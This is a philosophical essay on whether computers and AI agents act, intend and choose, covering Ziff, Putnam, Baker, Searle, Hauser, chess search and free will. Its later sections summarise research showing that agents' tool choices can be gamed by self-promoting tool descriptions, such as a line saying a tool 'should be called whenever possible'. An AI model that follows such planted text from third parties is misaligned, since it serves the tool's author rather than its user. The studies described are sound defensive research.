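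The idea that people search a store when they remember is much older than computers. Around the year 400, Augustine described his memory as a storehouse from which some things came at once and others took a longer search. He knew what it was like to try to remember but had no idea how his brain did it, and he took the image from real storehouses. A clerk at a filing cabinet literally searches a store, and a phone probably does too, but the phrase may be only a metaphor for what people do when they remember. "Searching her memory" sounds like thinking because the person is trying to recall something, and a phone can search a store without trying to recall anything.

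## Being programmed to act and acting

Someone who tries to recall Novak's name is doing something. When a phone looks the name up, the phone may be doing something too, or it may only be an instrument that its owner and programmer use to do something. The philosopher Paul Ziff took the second view of robots, including any that might one day look and behave exactly like people.

### Ziff's case against robots

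In *The Feelings of Robots*, a paper from the late 1950s, Ziff argued that only living creatures can have feelings and that robots, which people assemble from manufactured parts, aren't alive. He meant this as a point about language, holding that "the robot feels tired" contradicts itself if meant literally. He also held that a robot may calculate without literally reasoning, and voice an apology without literally making one. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that this argument doesn't depend on any particular technology, so building better robots doesn't by itself refute it.

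Ziff also made an argument about programming. He said that what a robot does will depend "on the whim of the man who makes it" (quoted in Long, 2010, *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*). An engineer could build one that acts tired after lifting a feather, or one that cries out when stroked gently. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about their makers.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued against Ziff three months later in a two-page reply, *Professor Ziff on robots*. The feather example is in any case weaker than it seems. Some nerve disorders make a light touch painful, and the patient's pain is real even though the reaction is out of proportion to the touch. The robot's cry seems to express no pain because we suppose that the engineer added only the cry. That is a good reason to doubt that this robot feels pain, but it wouldn't apply to a machine whose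 makers had not decided how it would react.

### Records, reprogramming and a flower made of gears

In 1964 Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar that has the same psychology as a human. Oscar's internal states play the same roles as ours, though he is made of different parts. Putnam examined several arguments that such a robot couldn't be conscious.

According to one argument, a robot only plays back behaviour, as a record plays music, so if we laugh at its joke, we are appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam answered that this ignores robots that learn. A robot that only held a library of routines, each imagined in full detail by its programmer, would resemble a record, but it could never learn anything the programmer didn't know, so it wouldn't have a human psychology. He asked his readers to imagine a robot that starts as helpless as a newborn, grows up among people, and eventually invents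 a joke. The programmer invented a system that could produce new jokes, not the joke itself, and he may be no better at predicting them than anyone else.

Another argument was that a robot has no character of its own, because somebody could reprogram it at any time to do the opposite of what it did before. Putnam compared this to a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen. If the patient can still learn and change, and perhaps even return to crime, the surgeon hasn't created a monster. Because the robot Oscar has the same psychology as a human being, engineers could reprogram him only to the extent that surgeons could reprogram a person.

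The philosopher Kurt Baier had proposed a version of this argument about feelings. Suppose a robot acts as if it were enjoying itself whenever a certain part of it jangles. An engineer could easily make it act as if the same jangling hurt, whereas Baier thought a pleasant experience is pleasant in itself. Putnam agreed that one could do this with a peripheral event, in a robot or in a person. But if the state behind the pleasure involved the structure of the whole brain, turning that same state into pain might be impossible.

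These replies work for Oscar largely because Putnam stipulated that Oscar is like us. Someone can replace all the programs on an ordinary laptop in an afternoon. But the fact that something is easy to change doesn't show that its current actions aren't its own, just as a person whom a surgeon could transform next week still has a character now.

Putnam also pointed out that both arguments rely on the robot being an artifact and on its maker having fixed its behaviour in advance. We might discover that we are artifacts too, and that our superintelligent makers anticipated every word we say. The arguments would then imply that we aren't conscious. This is a strong objection to Ziff's argument about programming, because nobody who learned this would conclude that his headaches had belonged to his makers.

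This doesn't address Ziff's claim about life, another version of which Putnam had heard from Ziff in conversation. Suppose something grows in the garden and looks like a flower, but turns out to consist of gears, wheels and tiny furnaces. We would call it a clever mechanism rather than an unusual plant, so structure, not behaviour, seems to decide whether something is alive. Putnam replied that we go by structure with plants because they do very little, but that how behaviour is organised counts for much more with something that looks and behaves like an animal. He found it arbitrary to say that, of two androids with the same psychology, the one made of soft material is alive and conscious while the one made of hardware is neither.

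Putnam concluded that we must decide, rather than discover, whether the robot Oscar is conscious. Until we decide whether to treat such robots as members of our linguistic community, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to include them, because discriminating by the hardness of a body seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. But his argument concerns robots with a complete human psychology, so it does not justify deciding that a phone is conscious.

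Long agrees with Ziff but gives a better reason than the engineer's whim. A fly that wriggles between someone's fingers seems to be trying to escape. A metal beetle that runs on a watch battery could make similar movements, but once we know what it is, we no longer think it is trying to do anything. Long attributes the difference to our knowledge that flies need to move, feed and avoid danger. A welding robot may repeat its routine when the parts are out of position, but any frustrated intentions belong to the people who run the production line.

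This identifies something that the robot lacks. But it doesn't follow that a purpose which comes from a designer can't also be the machine's. Natural selection gave the fly its urge to escape, and the urge is still the fly's. Long can reply that natural selection has no purposes, so nothing else has a claim to the fly's urge, whereas a robot's designer does have purposes. That is true, but more than one individual can have the same purpose. When a teacher gets a pupil to want to solve a problem, the wish is the pupil's too.

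### Searle on raising an arm

If a doctor lifts my arm, or it jerks in a seizure, the arm goes up but I haven't raised it. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that my arm went up from the fact that I raised it. Hauser reports that Searle's answer was the intention that caused the movement.

Searle concluded that behaviour is itself a mental notion. We can see a man's legs moving, but saying that he is walking to the shop implies that he wants to get there. Since Searle denied that computers have intentions, his position implies that they don't act. Hauser points out that, on this view, a word processor doesn't detect key presses and the chess computer Deep Thought never really played chess. The sorting program doesn't select a routine either.

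Searle denied that computers have intentions because of his general argument about programs and meaning. Anyone who rejects that argument can accept his account of action and still believe that computers act. Lynne Rudder Baker tried to show in a different way that they cannot.

### Baker's argument

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued as follows:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
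2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

She regarded line 1 as a matter of definition. Her account of intentions relied on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". A person can intend something, such as getting to a lecture on time, without ever saying so, even to herself.

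Baker used "irreducible first-person perspective" to mean the ability to think of oneself as oneself, and not merely as someone with a certain name or description. In her example, J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire, loses his memory after a blow to the head and ends up on a sheep farm in Vermont. When he reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson, he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Later he wins the Vermont lottery, and at about the same time he reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. He now believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not.

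J. Johnson can believe "I am wealthy" without believing "J. Johnson is wealthy", and vice versa, even though both beliefs are about him. Baker concluded that "I am wealthy" doesn't express the same belief as "J. Johnson is wealthy", or as any other sentence that refers to him in the third person. Oedipus, similarly, ordered a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he himself was the killer.

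Baker inferred from her argument that computers can't lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive. She also inferred that they can't be malevolent, make a promise, ask a question or even try to avoid mistakes. But she allowed, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts in a weak sense, as internal states with content, so her case doesn't depend on denying them all mental life.

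Line 1 is a reasonable definition of the kind of action that matters here, but a definition can't show that machines do nothing at all. The wind uproots trees without intending to, and a computer could likewise search without intending to, even if Baker is right about agents.

### Does an intention need an "I"?

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, argues against line 2. He thinks Castañeda's account is too demanding even for people. If a caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger" before climbing, he would lose seconds and probably his life. This objection isn't quite fair to Baker, since having a disposition to think something takes no time. But it does raise the question of what the thought contributes if the man can climb without having it.

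Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, on which someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if three conditions hold:

- she is in favour of doing the other thing;
- she believes that by doing the first she will do the other;
- this attitude and belief cause her to act, and they do so in the right way.

The words "in the right way" exclude lucky accidents. In an example that Berkich adapts from Davidson, Smith boards a plane marked "London" to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's belief and wish cause him to board, and he reaches the city he wanted, but only by chance.

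This account does not mention an "I". Baker could point out that Smith must believe that he himself will get to London by boarding. Berkich replies that a belief about oneself may be enough, even if one does not think of oneself as oneself. A robot could represent itself in this way without being self-conscious.

J. Johnson's story shows that this can't be quite enough. Suppose he reads that J. Johnson will recover a fortune if J. Johnson signs a paper at a certain bank. He may believe this and hope that J. Johnson gets the money, but he will stay on the farm. His belief is about himself, but he doesn't act on it because he doesn't connect it with his own movements. So something in line 2 is right, and an intention needs some special link to the one who will act.

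Baker's later work, which Berkich describes, suggests how modest that link can be. She distinguishes a rudimentary first-person perspective, which dogs and infants have, from a robust one that requires a concept of oneself. A dog that wants a bone digs where the bone is buried. It automatically perceives the world from its own position, and it doesn't need to work out who should dig, because its wants move only its own legs.

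A machine can have a link of that kind. Suppose a cleaning robot returns to its charger when its battery runs low. The battery sensor is connected to the robot's own wheels, so the robot doesn't have to identify which robot's battery is low. This doesn't prove that the robot forms intentions, which would also require wants and beliefs. But it makes the phrase "first-person perspective" a problem for Baker's original argument. If intentions require only a rudimentary perspective, line 3 is doubtful. If they require a robust one, line 2 implies that the dog has no intentions, though it surely digs because it means to get the bone.

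### Can a computer be wrong about who "I" is?

In 1981 Baker had two main reasons for believing line 3. One was that nobody could program a first-person perspective. A program transforms items of information by rules, and no amount of information about someone called J. Johnson compels the conclusion "that's me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. People who do draw such a conclusion start from other beliefs about themselves, so Baker thought that no set of rules could lead to the first such belief.

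Baker described the first-person perspective as what the philosopher Keith Gunderson would call a "program-resistant" feature of mentality. Gunderson more cautiously held that if programming can't produce a feature, this shows only that computers lack it for now, and future hardware might supply it. Baker disagreed because she thought a complete description of a computer would never need the first person.

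Baker's point about inference seems correct, but a program can give a machine an ability that the machine doesn't derive from information. The binary search goes back to line 2 without inferring from a list of facts that it should. Children likewise don't deduce their first thoughts about themselves from facts about a child with a certain name. Ordinary development somehow produces these thoughts, and Berkich complains that Baker never explains how. Until someone does, it is hard to be sure that no program could go through a similar development.

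Baker's other reason was that a computer's "I" is only a name. A computer can print "I am in state S", but a bottle of poison can also be labelled "Don't drink me". When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be mistaking a heart attack for heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is. Baker then imagined a computer called Q, which answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q always tells the two apart when asked about them by name, but when a question calls for an answer with "I", it answers as if it were R. Baker thought this sort of mistake is impossible from the first-person perspective.

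Something close to Q is easy to imagine today. A chatbot trained on the output of a rival company's chatbot might well give the rival's name when a user asked what it was. But such a case shows only that somebody could build a computer that misuses "I", not that every computer misuses it. If a woman answered every question about herself with facts about her sister, we would suspect that she had misunderstood the word "I" or was ill, not that women lack a first-person perspective.

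Baker might answer that a woman who spoke like this wouldn't be using "I" in the genuine first-person way. That makes genuine uses immune to the mistake by definition, and it doesn't settle whether a computer that never made the mistake would be using "I" genuinely.

Baker also drew a comparison with a refrigerator that defrosts itself. There is no difference between its defrosting itself and its defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself. In the same way, she held, "Q believes that it is faulty" never means more than "Q believes that Q is faulty". This is the most vulnerable part of her case, because a single computer in J. Johnson's position would refute it.

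### The robot arm and the printer

Wittgenstein distinguished between acting and merely moving in people, and Hauser looked for the same distinction in machines. A robot raises its arm when its program sends the arm up to flip a switch, but not when a technician lifts the arm to check its alignment or a short circuit makes it jerk upwards. Hauser argued that Searle must therefore give up either the claim that the robot has no intention or the claim that intentions separate raising an arm from an arm's going up.

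Hauser distinguished three grades of action, each of which includes fewer cases than the one before:

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merely causal | The right chain of causes runs through the thing | The wind uproots a tree |
| Full-blooded | The thing does it as an aim, not only as a side effect | A dog fetches a ball |
| Deliberate | A competent adult plans it | A premeditated crime |

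Hauser accepted that computers never act deliberately, in the sense that carries full legal and moral responsibility. But small children and animals don't either, and we still credit them with some mental life. The question that matters to him is whether machines ever act in the full-blooded sense.

To show that they do, he used cases in which one event has several descriptions. A man raises his arm to flip a switch, which turns on a light that alerts a prowler. He meant to turn on the light but not to alert the prowler, even though he did both with one movement. Searle allowed that this holds for animals without language. A dog that runs through a flower bed after a ball means to fetch the ball, not to tear up the flowers.

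Hauser then considered his own computer. When he gives the print command, its operating system initializes the printer, or gets it ready to work. The printer is east of the computer, so initializing it is also sending electric current east. But the computer is programmed to initialize the printer, not to send current east. If he moved the printer to the other side of the desk, the computer would send current west. Hauser took this to show that initializing the printer is the computer's aim and the current's direction is a side effect, and that this difference lies in the computer, not in how we describe it.

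However, water passes a similar test. Suppose rain runs down a hill and floods a cellar. If the cellar had been elsewhere, the water would still have run downhill, so by this reasoning it aims to go downhill and floods the cellar only as a side effect. Hauser can exclude the water because it has no program. But then the program has to do more than support predictions about what would happen in other circumstances, since the slope of the hill also supports such predictions.

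It is also unclear what the computer's aim is. Suppose someone unplugs the printer and connects a lamp to the same socket. If the computer sends the same signals as before, "send these signals to this socket" describes what it does better than "initialize the printer". The programmer wanted to initialize a printer, but that revives Ziff's suspicion that the aim is the programmer's. Hauser's case is stronger if the computer waits for the printer to respond, tries again if it doesn't, and stops once the printer is ready. Its behaviour then depends on whether the printer is ready, and not merely on a fixed sequence of signals.

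The binary search meets this standard fairly well, because it adjusts each step to the last comparison and stops when it finds Novak. The program that selects a sorting method does worse, because it never checks whether the routine it picked was quicker.

### Acting without a mind

In *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots*, Gunderson (1994) agreed with Hauser, against Searle, that some machines really do detect and calculate, and that these are acts in the full sense. But unlike Hauser, he denied that such acts are evidence of a mind. Because we have a firm intuition that these machines aren't conscious, he inferred that something can detect or calculate without having any mental properties. He called this the "dementalizability" of these acts.

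Hauser replied that acts of this kind give us some reason to ascribe mental properties to whatever performs them, and that doubts about consciousness aren't strong enough to cancel that reason. The two men therefore agree about what the machine does but disagree about whether it is evidence of mental properties.

Gunderson's position has the advantage of letting us say the obvious, that a phone searches for a contact, without also saying that it has a mind. Its weakness is the notion of a full-blooded act. If such an act is one that a thing performs as an aim, and having an aim is a mental property, then Gunderson has contradicted himself. He needs aims that aren't mental, which could be defined by what a machine does when something gets in its way, as the printer example allows. But a person who does something as an aim usually also wants it, and a machine that persists until some condition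 holds needn't want anything. Hauser therefore still needs a reason to treat persistence as a sign of wanting, and Gunderson still needs a reason to conclude that a thing without consciousness wants nothing, since the arm and printer examples supply neither.

### Programmed or trained

People still say of language models that they only do what somebody programmed them to do. If this means only that a model executes a program, it is true, but it can't show that the model doesn't act unless there is some independent reason to think that executing a program and acting exclude each other. (Whether a choice requires that one could have done otherwise is a separate matter.)

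The remark may instead mean that somebody decided beforehand what the model would do. Berkich compares this idea of programming to a wind-up toy car steered by plastic disks. As a disk turns, notches around its edge work a lever that steers the wheels, so whoever cut the notches chose the route. He argues that many machines are nothing like this. A car with an echo-locator could cut its own notches when it met an obstacle, and one with a goal could keep the notches that brought it closer. Programmers can also make random changes to many copies of a program, discard the copies that do badly, and repeat this until one does the job, without knowing how that copy works.

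Berkich says that, strictly speaking, a program of this last kind has no programmer. That goes a little too far, because people chose the test that decided which copies survived. People also choose what a language model learns from, so Ziff was right that the maker's wishes have a great influence. A company could train a model to complain of exhaustion after every short question. But the company, like the teacher of Turing's learning machine, doesn't decide every answer in advance.

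Training also changes the comparison with a record. If a language model tells a joke it memorised from its training text, we are appreciating the wit of whoever wrote the joke, who is almost certainly not the programmer. If it jokes about something the user mentioned a minute ago, there may be no earlier joke to play back. Putnam's answer then applies, although his robot learned by growing up among people, while the model learned mostly by predicting text.

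A clerk who is asked to find Novak's current address gets the aim from someone else, but we still say that the search is the clerk's own doing. Suppose a user gives a software agent the same task. The agent searches the contacts, finds an entry in Prague, notices a later message about a move, and checks the new address against an invoice. The user supplied the aim, but nobody supplied the steps, and we can explain why the agent went on after finding Prague by saying that it was looking for her current address. A more careful critic might say that a trained model has no aims except those that others give it, but that alone wouldn't show that the search isn't the agent's own doing.

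The clerk, however, has her own reasons for taking on the task. She may want to keep her job or to be helpful, and it matters to her whether she does. Long would say that nothing matters to the agent in this way, and it is not obvious what the agent would lose if the letter went to Prague. This is a serious difference, but it has nothing to do with programming. If a machine with nothing at stake can't act in the full sense, that is true whether a person wrote its rules or training produced them.

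The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground, compared possible routes and picked a way around obstacles. Berkich calls this only the crudest sort of forming an intention, and admits that one must still show that a computer can have the beliefs and attitudes Davidson's account requires.

### Reports of internal states

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can report on their own internal states, which seems to bear directly on Baker's third premise. In one kind of experiment, they take a pattern that normally goes with a certain topic, such as the sea, and add it to some of the numbers a model computes to produce its next word. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what.

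A model that imitates how people talk about their thoughts could output "yes, I keep thinking of something" whether or not anyone had changed its internal state. Experimenters should therefore compare runs with the added pattern to runs without it. If the model names the right topic much more often than chance and rarely reports a change when there was none, its report depends on its internal state. Experimenters must also rule out the possibility that the model got the topic from its own earlier output, which an outside observer could read equally well.

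Such a result would answer one of Baker's comparisons. She said that a machine printing "I" no more indicates a first-person perspective than a machine printing "pain" indicates feelings. A report that varies reliably with the state it describes is better evidence than a word the machine would print anyway. But it wouldn't refute her third premise, because she never denied that a machine could scan itself, and even a car's fuel gauge varies reliably with the state of the car. She claimed that for a machine there is no difference between a belief about itself as itself and a belief about a thing that happens to be itself.

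Testing that claim requires a machine in J. Johnson's position. Suppose several copies of a software agent share a log, and one of them reads in it that agent 7 has deleted a file by mistake. The copy reading the log is agent 7, but nothing in its input identifies it as agent 7. It begins writing a message advising agent 7 to restore the file. Then its harness adds the line "You are agent 7" to its input, and it stops writing and restores the file itself.

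In the weak sense of "belief" that Baker granted to computers, the agent believed all along that agent 7 should restore the file, but only later came to believe that it itself should. Replacing "it itself" with "agent 7" would leave out the change that explains why it acted. Baker said no description of a computer would ever require this distinction, but an ordinary arrangement of present-day software could produce it.

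A task that the agent files under "I" leads directly to its own next command, whereas "agent 7" was a name in the log before and after. This difference counts against a reply Baker could make, that the agent has merely learned to exchange one name for another. She could also say that this is not self-consciousness, and she may well be right. In 1981 she denied that anyone could list observable conditions sufficient for a first-person perspective, although she allowed that we might conceivably be justified in ascribing one to a machine. On that view, no experiment could prove her third premise false. But she called her own evidence for it largely linguistic, and the agent that mistakes itself for a colleague counts against that evidence whether or not it is conscious of anything.

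## Whether selecting an option is choosing: chess programs to software agents

A software agent that finds that a file has been deleted can restore it, report the loss or do nothing. If it restores the file, its user will probably say that it chose to. People have talked this way about chess programs for much longer, and a reader can work through a simple chess search by hand to see what "chose" might describe.

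### A two-step chess search

Suppose a program has three legal moves, A, B and C, and its opponent has two possible replies to each. The program works out the six positions that could result and scores each with a formula that counts the pieces on both sides and perhaps considers the safety of the kings. Higher scores are better for the program.

| Move | Value after one reply | Value after the other | Worst case |
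|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The program assumes that its opponent will make whichever reply is worse for the program. Move B could lead to 9, the highest number in the table, but a competent opponent will make the reply that leads to −1. The worst cases are 3, −1 and 2, so the program plays A.

The program doesn't need all six numbers. Once it has calculated that A guarantees at least 3 and that one reply to B leads to −1, it can drop B without looking at the other reply. It can drop C as soon as it finds the reply that leads to 2. A human player does the same when she rejects a move because she has seen one good answer to it.

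IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used this method, with many refinements, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. It had 480 chips designed for chess and examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second.

Searle denied that Deep Blue played chess. In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he adapted his Chinese room so that the symbols stand for chess positions and moves, though the man in the room doesn't know this. Searle said that neither the man nor the computer is playing chess. In his view, Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

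The engineers deserve credit for the machine, but none of them could have beaten Kasparov or even predicted its move in an unfamiliar position. The comparison with the Chinese room is also weaker than it looks, because the Chinese word for a hamburger refers to a food that exists outside the conversation, while a bishop in chess is defined entirely by the rules of the game. People can play with bottle tops, or with letters on a postcard. Searle has a better case if playing a game requires wanting to win or knowing that it is a game, since Deep Blue gave no sign of either. But people often choose without playing a game, so the machine may still have chosen its moves.

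### What choosing might require

A woman in a café orders tomato soup. We would normally say that she chose it, but we might hesitate if one of these things were missing:

- She had alternatives, such as another dish or leaving.
- She compared them, however briefly.
- She ordered the soup for reasons of her own, and not because a hypnotist had told her to.
- She could have ordered something else.

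The philosopher John Locke described a case in which someone has alternatives but couldn't have done anything else. A man wakes up in a room with a friend he has longed to see and gladly stays to talk, unaware that someone has locked the door. As far as he knows, he can stay or leave, and he has a good reason to stay. He couldn't have left, yet it seems natural to say that he chose to stay.

Dennett used the example of Martin Luther to argue that a free choice doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church and is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other". In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2024) replies that Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. List's reading of Luther seems better, though it doesn't help with the man in the locked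 room.

Comparing alternatives doesn't always produce a reason to prefer one. In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup is picking, because she has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take that particular one.

### What a deterministic machine can do

If the chess program contains no random element, it will play A whenever it reaches the position in the table, so it seems that it can't play C. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) defined "can" in a way that avoids this conclusion. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program has to consider actions that it could take but won't.

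Their definition treats the world as a set of machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can do, we imagine disconnecting its output wires and sending signals along them ourselves. If some series of signals would bring about a result, the machine can bring it about, even if its own program would never send those signals. McCarthy (2000) later opened a paper on free will with a similar distinction, "I can, but I won't". By this definition, the chess program can play C, because the signal for C would move the piece. It can't move a rook diagonally if the software that runs the board rejects illegal moves.

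This captures one ordinary use of "can", which describes the opportunities a situation offers. But it ignores everything inside the machine, so it is too broad as an account of choice. By this test, a man who is terrified of lifts can step into one, because his legs would carry him in if they received the right signals. Likewise, anyone can open a safe, because some series of turns will open it.

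In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) described a two-stage process in which a machine uses alternatives to select an action. The machine first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then takes the one whose consequences seem preferable. A deterministic mechanism makes the selection, but the machine generates the options using a nondeterministic theory, which treats moves A, B and C as though nothing had settled which one the program will play.

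The program needs this list. It can't save time by predicting its own move and considering only that one, because it would have to run the search to make the prediction. So to reach the answer, it has to treat all three moves as open, even though the answer was always going to be A.

McCarthy pointed out that chess programs go beyond the first level because they also consider what each move would allow the opponent to do. He thought people feel free because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options. He thought free will comes in degrees, and he distinguished having choices from being conscious of having them. The program in the example has choices in his sense, but it does not represent itself as facing three options.

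### Two chess programs in one computer

In *Who's Afraid of Determinism?* (2002), Christopher Taylor and Dennett argued that a deterministic program could sometimes have done otherwise. They imagined two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. The games vary because the programs use pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed calculation. Restarting the series with the same initial number reproduces every game exactly.

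Suppose a chess program loses a game it would have saved by castling, a move that takes the king to safety. Could it have castled? If we replay the game from exactly the same state, it never will. Taylor and Dennett thought we learn nothing about the program from this test, because any deterministic program would repeat itself. We learn more by changing the circumstances slightly, for example by giving the program's random-number generator a different starting number, and seeing whether it castles in similar positions. One program might castle in a third of these games, while another never does because its programmer left the move out. Only the first program could have castled, and anyone who wants to improve the programs needs to know this.

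We judge people's abilities in much the same way. If a golfer misses a short putt and says she could have holed it, we consider how often she holes similar putts, without trying to recreate the exact state of her muscles and the grass.

Incompatibilists believe that nobody could have acted differently if determinism is true, and they will say that Taylor and Dennett have answered a different question. The question was whether the program could have played differently in this game, and the other games started from different numbers. Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for incompatibilism, using the example of a judge who could prevent an execution by raising his hand but doesn't. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before the judge's birth together entail that his hand stays down. If he had raised it, either the laws or that earlier state would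 have been different. The judge has no power over either, so van Inwagen concluded that he could not have raised his hand. The chess program likewise has no power over its code or its initial number.

Some compatibilists reply that "he could have raised his hand" means only that he would have done so if he had chosen to, which may be true even if determinism is true. But a man who is terrified of lifts might also step into one if he chose to, and he can't bring himself to choose it. Taylor and Dennett can handle this case better, because the man refuses to step in under almost any similar circumstances. The weakness of their account is that the chess program castles in some other game because of a number it had no part in selecting.

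This dispute doesn't do much to separate people from machines. If choosing requires that one could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, and human brains are deterministic, no person has ever chosen anything. If brains aren't deterministic, an engineer could make the chess program indeterministic too, by giving it random numbers from radioactive decay. The program might then castle or not castle from exactly the same state, but hardly anyone would say that the random numbers had made it able to choose. Incompatibilists who believe in free will generally agree that chance isn't enough and that a person must also control what happens. They would need to show that people have this control and that a machine with a random element lacks it. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, who think people can have free will even if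 determinism is true.

### How an agent selects a tool

A chess program's alternatives come from the rules of chess, but a software agent gets many of its alternatives as text. The harness adds each tool's name to the model's input, along with what the tool does and what information it needs, such as a city or a date. The model then writes a call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies this information. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, code outside the model reads the call and sends it to the tool. The harness adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

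Their textbook includes a tool called "is_prime", described as checking whether a number is prime. When a user asks about 97, the model writes a call containing that number. An ordinary program divides 97 by every number from 2 to 9, finds that none divides it exactly, and returns "True", which the model uses to answer the user. When a call fails, the harness can give the model the error message, and the model may then correct the call, try another tool or report the failure.

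The programmer wrote a formula for comparing the two sorting routines, but nobody wrote one for comparing the tools. Instead, the model uses the request and the tools' descriptions to calculate how likely each tool's name is to appear in the call. It is hard to tell from these calculations whether the model is comparing the tools, but researchers can change the descriptions and see whether it selects a different tool.

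### Tools that praise themselves

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models 258 requests that each needed one tool, along with two copies of that tool whose names differed only in a final 1 or 2. When the descriptions were identical, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It sometimes used both. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, never correctly used the second. The researchers therefore ran all their later comparisons with the tools in both orders.

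They then added a sentence to one of the descriptions, saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than 7 to 1. The ratio for Qwen was almost 8 to 1. Position can't explain this result, because the edited tool came first in only half of the cases. Even if GPT-4.1 had used it in all of those, the other 28.3 percentage points would have to come from cases in which it was second.

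Other additions had smaller effects that depended on the model. Adding "Developed by Google" led GPT-4.1 to use the edited tool 1.4 times as often as the original, but it made no difference to Qwen. When the researchers combined the claim about effectiveness with a longer description, an example and several other claims, the ratios rose to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 for Qwen. Of the ten models they tested, o4-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason before answering, was the most sensitive to the claim about effectiveness. Given both versions, it correctly used the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none.

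These models may still be responding to reasons. A claim that a tool is the most effective is a weak reason to use it, but it was the only one they had. Someone who knows nothing about glue might well buy the one labelled strongest. Preferring the first of two identical tools isn't irrational either, because a model that needs one tool has to break the tie somehow. GPT-4.1 also used at least one of the tools correctly in roughly 80% of cases, with or without the added sentence.

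The models seem to be poor judges of reasons, however. A careful shopper discounts a label's claims because she knows the manufacturer wrote them. Faghih and colleagues point out that nothing in the present system ties a tool's description to what the tool does, yet the boast strongly influenced which tools the models selected. A sentence that made no claim about quality also had an effect. When the researchers added only that the function "should be called whenever possible", an instruction from a writer with no authority over the user's agent, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool three times as often as the original.

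### Interchangeable services

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied real online services rather than copies of one tool. They assembled ten groups of five services that could do the same task, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language, and generated 100 requests for each group. They gave each model every request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

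A model with no preferences would use each service 20% of the time. The researchers measured how far a model departed from this by adding up the gaps between each service's share and 20%, then halving the total. The score is 0 if the shares are equal and 0.8 if one service gets every call. The seven models' average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for preferences among services and, on the same measure, from 0.17 to 0.50 for preferences among positions in the list. Position tended to matter more when no service was a clear favourite.

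The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the meaning of the request, which is roughly what one would expect of something that selects tools for a reason. But even with six other features included, such as description length, the researchers could explain less than 40% of the variation. Replacing descriptions with random text generally changed the selections more than replacing names did. Some preferences remained even when the researchers scrambled the names and all the descriptions, so those preferences can't have depended on what the text said about the services.

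Training can also create a preference. The researchers trained a small model further on text full of references to one language-identification service, and that service's share of the calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Advertising affects people in a similar way, and we don't usually deny that someone who buys a familiar brand has chosen it, though we might wonder how far the preference is her own.

Blankenstein and colleagues reduced the bias by having a language model list the services that can handle a request and then having the computer draw one of them at random. In their test, 99.6% of the services the model listed were suitable, although it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. The model therefore did well at identifying suitable services, which is the part of the task for which there are reasons. The random draw was only picking in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, because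 it selected one service without a reason to prefer it to the others on the list.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to influence. Neither study tested whether a model would use a worse tool because it had a better description. An informative experiment would give an agent a tool that is described as the best but returns obviously wrong results, and test whether the agent switches to one with a plainer description. If it did, it would be responding to evidence from its own earlier calls, which is a better reason for choosing a tool than anything in the description.

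### List and Martela on free will in AI

List thinks that some AI systems may have free will. He proposes three conditions: the system must act on beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. To find out whether a system meets them, he asks whether we can explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices than as a mechanism.

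List thinks that whether a deterministic computer meets the requirement of alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. Its complete electronic state fixes what happens next, which seems to rule out alternatives, but a description of an agent's beliefs, goals and situation leaves out most of that state. For example, an agent may want a weather forecast for Paris and believe that two services can supply it. That description fits one electronic state that leads to the first service and another that leads to the second. List concludes that both actions are possible at the level of agency.

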